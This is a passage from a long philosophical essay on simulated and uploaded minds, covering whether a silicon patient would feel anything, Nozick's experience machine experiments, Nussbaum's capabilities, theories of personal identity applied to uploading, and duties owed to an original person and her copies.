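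Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that during gradual replacement the patient's thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign, and then stop, while the body went on talking. They cite artificial limbs as partial support. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a phantom limb, new users find a prosthesis unnatural, and artificial limbs work better when surgeons reroute living nerves to connect with them. This evidence fits functionalism at least as well. An artificial arm does not send the brain the signals the old arm sent, so both sides should expect it to feel strange. Wearers can also say that it feels strange, which Joe could not.

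They also say it would count against them if a patient behaved as before and reported no change after complete replacement. But if behaviour survives replacement, as they predict, the patient's reports presumably do too, since speaking is behaviour. A silicon patient's statement that she felt fine would therefore not settle whether she felt anything. The same problem affects Chalmers, who expects her to say she feels fine and most people to believe her. Without a way to detect experience apart from what people say and do, anyone judging Marta's case has to decide whether it is harder to accept that a rational person could be wrong about all her own feelings or that a person with no living body could feel.

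### The experience machine

Suppose Marta does feel the cold and enjoy her bread. If how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside, that settles the second question too, because a simulation could give people everything that is good for them by giving them the right experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a famous objection to that view in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes his later, sharper version. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being in love. Once inside, you forget that you chose it. Its owners are trustworthy, everyone else may have one, and you would stay for life. Most people say they would not enter. The usual explanation is that they want to do things and not merely seem to do them, and many philosophers have concluded from this that contact with reality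 is good for us in itself.

When Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine to students, 84 per cent refused to plug in. In a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven, 71 per cent refused. Weijers judged that 34 per cent of the students who refused in his study had not accepted part of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to people outside the machine.

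Felipe De Brigard reversed the case. He asked undergraduates, whom the Chronicle of Higher Education describes as having no previous exposure to philosophy, to imagine learning that they had lived their lives so far inside a machine and could now unplug. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the third didn't describe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, and preferring a pleasant illusion to a cell does little to show indifference to the truth. About half chose reality in the other two versions, with little difference between them. That is still far below the proportion who refuse to plug in.

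De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, likewise argues that this bias best explains why people refuse the machine. To reduce its influence, he asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. In this version, 55 per cent chose the machine. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version, and Weijers used intermediate versions to break down the difference. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and neutralising the status quo for another 12. On those figures, status quo bias does influence the choice but explains less than a third of the difference.

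It is not obviously a bias, either. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people may be trying to keep their existing relationships, which is sensible. If an engineer offered Marta a body and a flat in Rotterdam, she might turn them down because her sister lives in the simulated town. A Rotterdam baker might refuse to move into the simulation for the same reason. We would learn a good deal from their answers about what each would lose by moving, but not much about which life is better.

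Another experiment suggests that people mind losing contact with the world as well as having their lives changed. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces the same good feelings but leaves the taker in ordinary surroundings, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is also more familiar than a machine, so the wording may explain some of the increase. The philosopher Roger Crisp avoids the problem of switching lives by comparing two lives that feel identical, one real and one in a machine. When Rowland tested a case of this kind, more than 90 per cent of respondents said a stranger should choose the real life, but they could not answer that the two were equally good.

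The experiments weaken the argument from majority refusal without showing that reality is worth nothing. Even in Weijers's most favourable case, 45 per cent chose reality for the stranger. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations for refusal and points to people who find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life. That example raises a different possibility, because Second Life users deal with other people and know they are in a virtual world.

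### Whether Marta's bakery is real

Nozick's machine cuts its user off from other people and gives him successes he chose in advance. Marta's town could differ in both respects. If the computer models her neighbours in as much detail as it models her, and if such models have experiences, then her sister really loves her and a customer can really be disappointed by a loaf. Her business may also fail. Whether she is under an illusion depends on what she knows, and the town's makers could tell her that it is simulated.

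Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual things are real. A virtual loaf is a digital object, a data structure in a computer that has effects, such as making a neighbour feel full. Someone who has always lived in a simulation is also mostly right about it. Marta learned the word "bread" from digital loaves, so when she says the bread is burning, she is talking about those loaves, and they are burning in the sense that she and her neighbours give to "burning". Chalmers concludes that people in a virtual world can make real choices, do real things and live meaningful lives.

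Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman reply that virtual objects are fictional, and that the data behind them works like a prop in a game of make-believe. This is plausible for a visitor with a headset, who knows what bread is and pretends that the virtual object is bread. It is harder to apply to Marta, because virtual bread is the only kind she has, so it is unclear what she would be pretending it is.

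Chalmers recognises that a virtual thing can be real without being a real thing of the original kind. A virtual calculator is a calculator, because it does sums, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. The simulated computer and the simulated storm differ in the same way, and the difference matters for obligations. Someone who promised advice to a resident of Marta's town could keep that promise there. But a relief agency that owed bread to a hungry man in Rotterdam could not meet that obligation in the town, however real Marta's loaves were.

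### What the simulation would have to supply

In *Creating Capabilities* (2011) and earlier work, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which are things people should have the chance to do and be. She argues that a government must secure each of them for every citizen up to a threshold, and that plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. Capabilities are opportunities, so someone who fasts by choice still has the capability for nourishment, unlike someone who is starving. Nussbaum wrote the list for embodied human beings, and it includes several things that no one could learn from a report of how Marta feels.

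| Capability | Could a simulation supply it? | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Life of normal length | In altered form | It lasts while somebody runs the computer, and it has no natural span |
| Bodily health, food and shelter | In altered form | The program sets hunger and illness, and the physical risks are to hardware and power |
| Bodily integrity, movement and reproductive choice | In altered form | Software could prevent assaults, but operators could change her directly |
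| Senses, imagination and thought | Yes | The modelled senses must be rich, and she needs an education |
| Emotions | Yes | She needs others who can return her attachment |
| Practical reason | Yes | Nobody may edit her values to make her content |
| Affiliation | Yes, among simulated people | Company with embodied people needs a link to the outside |
| Living with other species and nature | Not by itself | Living animals and plants are outside the computer |
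| Play | Yes | She needs time and company |
| Political and material control | Partly | She can vote and own a shop in the town, but the machine belongs to someone else |

Marta's health might well improve, since her makers could leave out influenza and back pain, and few people would call that a deprivation. But she would depend on technicians in a way that nobody with a body depends on a doctor, because a fault or an unpaid electricity bill could stop the whole town at once. Laws against physical assault would not be enough to protect her bodily integrity, since an attacker would need only a password and could make her enjoy what was done to her. She would also need rights over her own data that no embodied person has ever had to claim.

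If Marta wanted a child, a program might combine features of two modelled parents and start a modelled infant brain, with or without a modelled pregnancy. The operators would have to provide the computing power, so she could have a child only with their permission. Ageing could become optional, and there might then be no normal length of life, which Nussbaum uses to define premature death. In Rotterdam, a daughter takes over the bakery because her mother is tired. If Marta stays thirty-five for two centuries, her daughter may have to wait a long time to take over.

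Living with other species is the hardest of Nussbaum's capabilities to provide in a simulation, because she means living in relation to animals, plants and the world of nature, which existed before us and exist independently of us. If a neuron-level model of a person can have experiences, so can one of a dog, and Marta's simulated dog might be good company. But the swifts that nest under a real bakery's roof gain nothing from a modelled swift. A camera and a robot might let Marta tend a garden in Rotterdam, which would give her some contact with the living world and a stake in whether the garden survived.

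### A worse life and a different one

The table does not show that Marta's life is worse than an embodied one. Nussbaum has extended her approach to other animals and judges each by the form of life characteristic of its species, so a deer is not deprived by being unable to vote. If Marta belongs to a new kind of being, perhaps she should have her own list, one that does not require meadows.

How far this helps depends on how Marta's makers build her. A close model of a human brain has human needs, including a need for touch and perhaps a longing for open country. If Marta has those needs and the town doesn't meet them, her life is worse in a way she can feel. If her makers simulate touch and open hills well, her life may be very good, and differ from an embodied one mainly in what the touch and the hills are made of. They could also remove the needs, but she would then be less a simulated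 human being and more a new kind of creature.

Some obligations depend only on how good a life is. Anyone who runs a simulated person has a duty not to make her life miserable, and a good life would satisfy that duty even if it were not a human life. Other obligations require a particular kind of good. If a city owes its children safe water and somewhere to play outdoors, it owes them those things for the bodies they have. Some other pleasure would not be a substitute, just as the cruise in Goodin's example does not make up for a bereavement. If people also have a duty to keep embodied human life going, no amount of happiness in Marta's life would fulfil it.

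## Whether an uploaded mind would be the same person

Marta, the simulated baker, was not copied from a living person. Suppose instead that engineers uploaded the mind of a living baker in Rotterdam, and that the uploaded mind has experiences. It remembers her mother's kitchen and knows which customers pay late. If it is the baker, her friends still owe her the visits they promised. If it is a new person with her memories, they may owe it kindness, but they have not made it any promises.

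"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike or numerically the same individual. Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so, on his account of consciousness, has the same kinds of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. His argument that a silicon system can have the same kinds of experience as a brain therefore doesn't show that anyone would survive a move to silicon.

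### Three routes and two arguments

Chalmers describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to do the neurons' work and replace them one by one, as the chips did in his argument about consciousness. The replacements may sit in the skull or run on a distant computer that exchanges radio signals with what remains of the brain. Non-destructive uploading would leave the brain unharmed, but it needs far finer imaging than Chalmers expected soon when he wrote.

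His argument against survival starts from the non-destructive route. A scanner copies a man called Dave without hurting him, so there are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the body, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's flat and friends because he is Dave. The argument then runs:

1. In non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in non-destructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
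3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the same information reaches the same computer either way, and it would be odd if destroying a brain in another room turned DigiDave into Dave. The first premise is also hard to reject. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so if DigiDave is also Dave, then DigiDave and BioDave are the same person, even though one has a biological body and the other runs on a computer.

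The argument that a person would survive uploading starts with a hypothetical gradual upload. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a circuit that works the same way, until none of the original is left after a hundred months.

1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person as he was just before it.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the man with the silicon brain is Dave, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.
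3. Therefore the man with the silicon brain is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say which month's replacement killed Dave. If the surgeons worked in smaller steps, the objector would have to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill. One could say instead that Dave dies gradually, but Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone. He adds that Dave could stay awake throughout. If no single replacement interrupts Dave's stream of consciousness, the same stream continues from beginning to end, which Chalmers regards as very strong grounds for saying that Dave remains the same person.

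A further argument extends this result to destructive uploading:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant destructive uploading.
3. Therefore he survives instant destructive uploading.

The case for the second premise is that the process could be shortened from a hundred months to hours and then to seconds, with no obvious point at which its speed would begin to matter. But the argument's conclusion contradicts that of the argument against survival, so at least one premise in the two arguments is false. Chalmers leans towards survival but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. When carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, each new plank joins an existing ship, whereas a copy built from scratch has no such history. In *The Fallacy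 of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the common preference for gradual replacement.

### Psychological continuity

Choosing between the premises requires a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. The most popular theories appeal to psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character in which later states depend on earlier ones. If psychological continuity is enough, the baker survives both destructive and gradual uploading.

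In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) uses two thought experiments to argue against the view that survival requires keeping the same body. In the first, you will have a stroke tonight that destroys many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens can make an exact replica of you, but with healthy arteries, and only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica live. In the second, everyone learns that alien machines have been replacing each person's body with a duplicate every night during sleep, to protect them from radiation. Walker doubts that anyone would conclude that they were born that morning and that their children were someone else's.

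These cases have some force, though the first rests on an informal poll. The choice in that case is supposed to be purely selfish, but people may find it hard to stop caring about their families and their work. In the second case, a defender of bodily theories can say that people would have made a shocking discovery about themselves but would go on using their driving licences.

The harder problem for psychological theories is that a computer able to run one copy of the baker could also run two. Both copies would be psychologically continuous with her, but she cannot be two people. Defenders usually add a no-branching condition, under which a later person is the baker only if nobody else at that time is psychologically continuous with her.

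Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that this condition has absurd results. A second copy in another city would determine whether the baker survived, even if it had no effect on the first. A scan as harmless as a hospital MRI would end her existence as soon as somebody ran the copy, because the woman in the scanner and the copy would both be continuous with her. If Martians were secretly scanning and copying you now, you could cease to exist halfway through this sentence, and a new person with your memories would finish reading it.

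A defender could say that the person stays with the body when a scan leaves it intact. Most people want that answer for non-destructive uploading, but Olson calls it unprincipled. If a person can survive a destructive scan without bodily continuity, it is unclear why bodily continuity should determine where the person ends up after a harmless one.

Olson also imagines two societies of admirers, each with a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before his death. The British society wants a replica to answer decades of questions, because it thinks Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same information on a computer in the same way. If running it is enough to bring him back, the British society has no way to make a mere replica.

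### Animals and brains

Olson thinks the deepest difficulty is that people are made of matter, and no material thing can continue without some continuity of matter. Nearly all the atoms in a dog may change during its life, but not all at once, and nobody can send a dog by telegraph. He considers branching and duplication less fundamental because they also affect science-fiction teleportation.

He thinks people appear to be animals, since the animal in the mirror has your size, weight and temperature and does everything you do. This view is called animalism. After a scan, the animal is still on the table, alive, injured or dead. The computer was never a microscopic embryo, as the animal was. Some philosophers hold that a person is a brain, but scanning doesn't move a brain to a computer either.

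The two bodily views differ about transplants. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), which defends survival through uploading, begins with a dying patient who must choose between two procedures. One uploads a scan of her brain to a supercomputer that controls a new body without a brain. The other is a dangerous transplant of her brain into such a body. A patient who thinks she is her brain should choose the transplant. An animalist would usually regard the transplant as moving one of her organs, so she has no selfish reason to choose either procedure.

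On both bodily views, destructive uploading kills the original, and non-destructive uploading leaves the original alive and creates somebody new. For gradual uploading, the animalist's answer depends on where the replacements are. If the chips stay in the skull and the heart keeps beating, the animal may survive with an artificial brain, as it would with an artificial hip, but it will still need food and grow old. If the brain's functions are moved by radio link to a data centre, the animal does not go with them. For someone who thinks that people are brains, the answer depends on whether a brain can turn into silicon and still be the same thing.

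Olson concedes that branching and duplication cases are much harder to construct for gradual uploading. He doubts that anyone believes people could survive the gradual procedure but not the instant one. However, *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2024) discusses whether people can survive some forms of uploading but not others.

Defenders of psychological continuity sometimes reply that a person is made of the same matter as the human animal without being identical to it, just as a statue is distinct from the lump of clay it is made of. A statue can have an arm replaced and so come to consist of a different lump. On this view, the baker might likewise come to consist of part of a computer. Olson answers that this restates the claim that persons can survive without continuity of matter and gives no reason to believe it.

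### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely, provided that it continues her closely enough. On his theory, if the baker's brain is destroyed and one copy runs, she survives as the copy because it is her closest continuer. If the scan leaves her unharmed, the woman who still has the original body is the closer continuer, so the copy is someone else. Gradual uploading poses no problem as long as there is only one candidate. If her body is destroyed and two equally good copies run, she doesn't survive, because neither is closest.

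This theory rejects the second premise of the argument against survival, so it can accept both that DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave lives and that he would have been Dave if the scanner had destroyed the brain. But it makes a person's survival depend on whether another copy exists. Suppose the baker's brain is gone and an uploaded mind wakes in Rotterdam. Whether that mind is the baker would depend on whether a technician in Oslo had started a second copy at the same moment, even though nothing about the mind in Rotterdam would differ. Many people find it hard to accept that something as important as being alive could depend on this.

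### Books, faxes and persons

Walker tries to avoid choosing between bodily and psychological theories of identity by distinguishing types from tokens. If the word "the" occurs twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. People can still read *Hamlet*, which is a type, even though Shakespeare's manuscript, a token of it, has disappeared. Walker proposes that bodily theories are right about token persons and psychological theories about type persons.

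On this view, destructive uploading ends one token of the baker while her type continues in another. Non-destructive uploading leaves the original token and adds a second. If a machine destroys the original and makes a thousand replicas, the type has a thousand new tokens, and nobody has to choose one as the real baker. Walker thinks this explains why people hesitate to enter a teleporter just to save three weeks of travel but might accept replacement to avoid a severe stroke. They lose a token in both cases, but the gain is large enough only in the second. He would presumably say that the type continues through gradual uploading, while the token's survival depends on whether bodily continuity is preserved during the replacement.

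Walker also gives a legal reason for society to adopt psychological continuity as its standard. If courts treated a replica as a new person, a murderer could kill his rival, enter a replicating machine and emerge innocent. This argument supports a legal rule better than it supports a claim about identity, because a legislature could forbid people to replicate themselves to escape punishment without deciding whether the replica is the same person.

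Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, asks what a mind would have to be for anyone to upload it. A fax machine sends instructions from which another machine prints a second sheet, while the original stays in the tray. A novel survives in new copies when the old ones burn, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs are. Goldwater explains the difference by saying that a novel is an abstract object that can have many instances and a painting is a single concrete thing. Sending information transmits only abstract objects of this kind, so a mind could be uploaded only if it were one.

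Goldwater therefore thinks a mind can be uploaded only if it is an informational object of this kind. Every accurate copy of such an object would have an equal claim to be the person, regardless of which came first, whereas copying a concrete thing produces only a facsimile. He takes no position on which kind of thing a mind is, but he argues that the leading theories of personal identity, including the memory theory that descends from John Locke, treat persons as concrete. When Locke imagines a prince's memories turning up in a cobbler's body, the prince's soul carries them there, so they are moved rather than copied.

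Goldwater also rejects the premise Chalmers uses to get from gradual to instant uploading. He argues that replacing a brain bit by bit turns someone into a cyborg but doesn't upload the brain, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it, since nobody else receives a copy. So surviving gradual replacement gives no reason to expect to survive instant uploading. The argument works well if the replacement chips stay in the skull, but less well if the replacements run on a distant computer, because information then does leave the body, one neuron at a time.

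A more basic objection to the informational view is that persons do things and abstract objects don't. Olson argues that a pattern can't change. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become round. People do change, for instance when they fall asleep. Goldwater replies that a composer can revise a symphony itself as well as a particular performance, and that when we say an abstract person runs, the body may be what runs. But someone who accepts this reply has to say that a person has a headache in much the same indirect way, through the body.

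### Parfit's division case

The theories so far assume that the important question is whether the later person is the baker. Derek Parfit denied this. He used the divided-brain case that Iglesias and colleagues borrowed, and supposed that either half of the brain could support the person's memories and character alone.

1. Surgeons move the left half of a woman's brain into a new body, and the right half is destroyed. The person who wakes remembers her life and has her character. It seems that she has survived.
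2. The same would be true if they moved only the right half.
3. Now they move both. Two people wake, Lefty and Righty, and each is related to her just as the single survivor was.
4. She can't be Lefty alone or Righty alone, because each has an equal claim and nothing could favour one of them.
5. She can't be identical with both. If she is Lefty and she is Righty, then Lefty is Righty. But Lefty could be asleep in Leeds while Righty is swimming in Cornwall.
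6. So she is identical with neither of them.
7. Yet her relation to Lefty contains everything it would have contained if the other half of her brain had been destroyed, and in that case she would have had all that matters in survival. Righty's waking up in another room can't take any of that away.
8. So she has what matters in survival without being identical with anyone who exists after the operation.

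Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is relation R, meaning psychological connectedness and continuity, which one person can have with two successors. He also thinks the relation can have any cause, so a teleporter or a computer could preserve it. Dave could therefore have what matters in both BioDave, the biological original, and DigiDave, the upload. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the argument from non-destructive uploading, though he notes that it leaves an uncomfortable question about whether DigiDave then has the same rights as BioDave.

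An animalist can reject the first step. If the woman is an organism, moving half her brain doesn't move her, and the person who wakes was never her. The double operation then creates no special puzzle, because she wouldn't have survived the single one either. This position is consistent, but many people find the first step very plausible, and an animalist has to explain why. One possible explanation is that the woman might care about the person who wakes much as she cares about her own future, even though that person is somebody else. That would support Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters.

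Another reply preserves identity by changing how many people we count before the operation. Some philosophers think that people extend through time as they do through space, so that a person's childhood is part of her, just as her hand is. On David Lewis's version, there were two people all along, who shared every stage of their lives until the operation, like two railway lines that run on the same track before they diverge. Lefty is one of these people and Righty is the other, so nobody becomes two. This view implies that two people were lying in the hospital bed before the operation, although there seemed to be only one.

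Olson thinks this account of time offers the best defense of uploading, because it implies that a conscious being extends from the baker's body into the computer. But he doubts that this being is a person. The same theory also allows a being made up of your past and a stranger's future, and its survival would be no comfort to you if you were about to be executed. The being that extends into the computer would count as a person only if its later stages mattered to its earlier ones in the way that people's own futures matter to them.

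Olson tests this by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly, run the copy, and let him choose whether they torture the copy or the man with his body. If a copy preserved what matters, a selfish person should be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and he suspects most people would agree. He admits that he isn't very confident and might be mistaken about his own interests, as a follower of Parfit would say he is. Walker reports that Parfit compared preferring the original body to wanting one's original wedding ring rather than a perfect duplicate.

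The test weakens the case for uploading more than it weakens the division argument. Lefty and Righty each receive half of the woman's living brain, so both are physically and psychologically continuous with her, while the copy in the kidnappers' computer is only psychologically continuous with her. Someone could therefore accept that identity isn't what matters in the division case and still think that a computer copy lacks whatever does matter. Parfit's argument extends to the copy only with his additional claim that any cause of relation R will do, which the division case doesn't establish.

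Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees with Parfit that personal identity isn't what matters but draws a different conclusion. He wants to know whether he will be the one having some future experiences. For that, he thinks the minimal self has to continue, meaning the point of view from which someone has experiences, and he argues that neither a particular body nor a set of memories guarantees it. He thinks there is a definite answer, but the uploaded mind would say it was him either way, and nobody has a theory that could settle the matter. He concludes that a dying person should probably accept the upload because there is nothing to lose. Critics could question whether there must be a definite answer. In the division case, there would have to be a fact about which half of the brain keeps the point of view, or whether both or neither do, even though nothing else about the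 halves favours any of these outcomes.

### A scan, two copies and a death

A clinic scans a woman called Ines on Monday and sends her home unharmed. On Tuesday it starts two copies on separate computers. That evening Ines calls her brother and ends an eleven-year quarrel. On Wednesday she has a heart attack and her body dies.

| Theory | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Ines has ceased to exist, and three new people have her memories | One of the new people dies |
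| Psychological continuity, with the body deciding between rivals | Ines has the body, and the copies are new people | Ines dies |
| Animalism | Ines is the animal that went home | Ines dies |
| Closest continuer | Ines has the body, which makes her the closest continuer | Ines dies, and neither copy is closer to her than the other |
| Type and token | One type has three tokens | The original token ends, and the type has two left |
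| Persons as informational objects | One person has three instances | One instance is lost |
| People extended through time, with each branch a person | Three people shared a life until Monday and now live apart | One of the three dies |

The first row is the hardest to believe because it implies that Ines stopped existing while she was making coffee, and that the woman who made peace with the brother had existed for less than a day. The other rows differ about Wednesday mainly because they count differently, but in all of them somebody or something ended with the body.

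The copies hold Ines as she was on Monday. Neither of them knows about the call, and if her brother rang one of them on Thursday, she would still be angry with him. So even if the copies are Ines, not everything about her survived. Walker sets aside the divergence of replicas by considering the instant they wake, when they are still alike, but by Wednesday that instant has passed. Unlike copies of a novel, the three versions of Ines change, as if three editors had started to revise the same manuscript. Someone who treats a person as a type has to say how much revision a type can bear before it becomes a different one.

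The timing also matters more than it should. If the clinic had stored the scan and started a single copy on Thursday, the copy would have had no living rival. Under both the theory that rules out branching and the closest-continuer theory, Ines could then have woken up with two days missing, so a technician's choice of starting date would have decided whether she was alive. For an animalist, the date makes no difference, because she died on Wednesday whether or not anybody ran a copy. For Parfit, which one is Ines matters much less than how she is related to each of them. On Monday she has relation R to both copies, but what she thinks and does after the scan has no effect on either.

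### How philosophers divide

Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Most of those invited worked in English-speaking countries, and the rest had published in English. On personal identity, about 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological one, and 15 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology.

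The survey asked everyone about a "Teletransporter (new matter)", with "survival" and "death" as the main answers. About 35 per cent chose survival, 40 per cent death and 25 per cent something else. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* (2020) gives the uploading question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" A little over half of respondents to that question chose death, and just over a quarter chose survival. It was one of sixty additional questions. The survey put each of these to a random sixth of participants and let the others volunteer, so about 1,100 people typically saw each one.

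The survey is good evidence that philosophers who publish in English disagree about uploading, and that neither view is fringe. Earlier figures suggest that philosophers' answers follow their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 per cent of those who held a psychological view thought that people would survive teletransportation, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view. The overall totals for 2009 and 2020 are not comparable, because the later survey reached a much wider group and counted skipped questions differently.

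The survey results can't establish who is right, and they don't isolate views about identity. The question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or instant, which could change the answer of anyone who thinks only the gradual route is safe. It also doesn't specify that the emulation is conscious. Someone who believes that computers feel nothing would answer "death" even if they had no view about whether a conscious copy would be the same person. This may partly explain why fewer respondents chose survival for uploading than for the teletransporter, which at least produces a living body.

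## Whether uploading can fulfil a duty to a living person

When Ines had a heart attack and her heart stopped, two digital copies of her were already running. Theories of personal identity disagree about how much of her survived, but an ambulance crew would not have needed to settle that question to know that they ought to try to restart her heart. What people owe a living person may therefore depend on more than whether something of her continues elsewhere.

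The duty not to kill someone and the duty to rescue her could each have any of three bases. If they depend on numerical identity, protecting somebody exactly like her does not fulfil them. If they depend on psychological continuity, an accurate upload might receive everything she was due. If they depend on her claim over her own body, nobody may destroy that body without her agreement, whatever happens to her memories. An ordinary murder ends the individual, breaks the continuity and violates the claim, so it is little help in deciding which one matters. A scan that leaves the original alive is more useful for this, because the upload is psychologically continuous with her while she remains a separate individual with her own body.

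### The original who wakes up

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes a traveller who "faxes" herself to Mars. A machine on Earth scans her brain, and another on Mars builds a body that works identically. He asks what should happen to the original, and whether anyone would agree to travel this way knowing that someone would then shoot the original painlessly in the head.

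Suppose that a clinic offers the same service with a computer in place of Mars. It scans a surveyor called Ruth under anaesthetic, and by noon an accurate, conscious copy of her is running. The staff meant to give Ruth a lethal injection while she slept, but they are late, and at one o'clock she sits up and asks for her coat. Someone who thought the clinic could still go ahead might argue:

1. The duty not to kill people protects what matters in their survival.
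2. The copy preserves what matters in Ruth's survival.
3. Therefore killing Ruth breaks no duty to her.

Most people would reject the conclusion. On most theories of identity, the woman asking for her coat is Ruth and the copy is somebody else, so the copy's good health doesn't benefit Ruth. Even someone who counts them as two instances of one person has to explain why the clinic may end an instance that objects. The first premise also leaves out Ruth's authority over her own body, which she hasn't given up.

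A defender of psychological continuity can agree that the injection would be wrong and explain why without appealing to identity. Ruth has begun to have experiences that the copy lacks, she wants to go on living, and she refuses. None of this was true when the clinic scanned her. Parfit thought that having two successors would be about as good as ordinary survival. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that this gives surprisingly little weight to the fact that two successors would have twice as many years to live between them. If Parfit was right, Ruth might reasonably have decided beforehand that one successor was enough, but that decision about her future was hers to make. Once both are awake, each has a future to lose, and the copy can't consent to the injection on Ruth's behalf.

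A bolder defender could say that Ruth's fear is a mistake. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, imagines a man, John, who lets a researcher duplicate him in a perfect copying machine. Beforehand, the researcher asks John which of the two men to jab with a pin afterwards, and John can see no reason to prefer either. After the copying, the John the researcher picks is afraid and the other is visibly relieved. Hayworth concludes that evolution gave people an instinct to protect a single body, and that this instinct makes no sense once there are copies.

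Even if that is right, Ruth's refusal binds the clinic, just as a patient's refusal binds a surgeon even when it rests on a mistaken belief. The symmetry between the two Johns also gives the clinic no reason to kill Ruth rather than delete the copy. In the story, the John who has escaped the pin offers to take it himself, as he might for a brother, rather than treating the other John's arm as equivalent to his own.

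A copy could matter more when the duty is to rescue someone. If Ruth falls into a river, a passer-by who knows about her copy should still throw her a rope. But suppose an unscanned man is drowning beside her and there is only one rope. Some people would think it fair to throw it to him, because his death would end everything he was, while much of Ruth would carry on. That may be a good way to choose when nobody can meet both claims. But the copy would not have met Ruth's claim, so if a second rope turned up, the passer-by should throw it to her.

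Destructive scanning does in one step what the clinic planned to do in two, but this doesn't quite prove that it is killing. The clinic could give the injection a minute after the scan, a second after it, or at the same moment. A living body dies in each case, but the shorter the gap, the fewer experiences Ruth loses that the copy lacks, and with no gap she loses none. She also then has no chance to object, although that is different from agreeing.

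Someone who thinks that Ruth is that body, or its brain, will think the timing makes no difference. Destructive scanning kills her, and if she asked for it, the clinic has done something close to voluntary euthanasia. A defender of continuity will say the late injection was wrong because Ruth refused it and had begun to have new experiences after the scan, so a scan that she wanted, with no gap before her death, may wrong nobody. But neither side can say that making the copy discharges the duty not to kill her, because then the clinic could kill her even as she was getting ready to leave.

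### Duplicates and backups

Philosophers and physicists have also asked how much value a duplicate adds. Kent imagines a group of 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared only their brains. Technicians have just enough time to scan them and can then continue their lives as emulations on isolated computers. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and are the same people as the patients. It would probably be cheaper to scan one patient, Alice, and run the same life a million times than to scan a million people and run each life once. If every run has the same value and values add up, a million runs of Alice's life are worth as much as the lives of a million different people, and the lower cost makes them the better choice.

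Kent distinguishes two ways of resisting this. "Replication futility" is the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, because her life is already part of the universe. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that repeating her life adds less than running a different person's would. He finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He also argues that whatever is true of identical lives must be nearly true of lives that differ only by an occasional flicker in the visual field, because a flicker hardly changes what a life is worth.

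If repetition adds nothing, deleting one of two identical runs may lose nothing. This does not apply to Ruth, whose life diverges from her copy's as soon as one of them is in a clinic and the other is adjusting to running on a computer. The value of a life also doesn't settle who has a claim to it. Kent mentions a sense of cosmic justice that makes it seem unfair to give Alice many lives and everyone else none. For anyone with a duty to rescue the patients, this unfairness matters more than the total, because giving Alice a million lives does nothing for Bob in the next bed.

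Aaronson proposes a rule for emulated minds that does not depend on whether they are conscious. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Under this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Deleting a copy that can be restored from another is at worst like damaging property. He thinks biological brains may differ because quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from copying them well enough, but he treats this as an open question.

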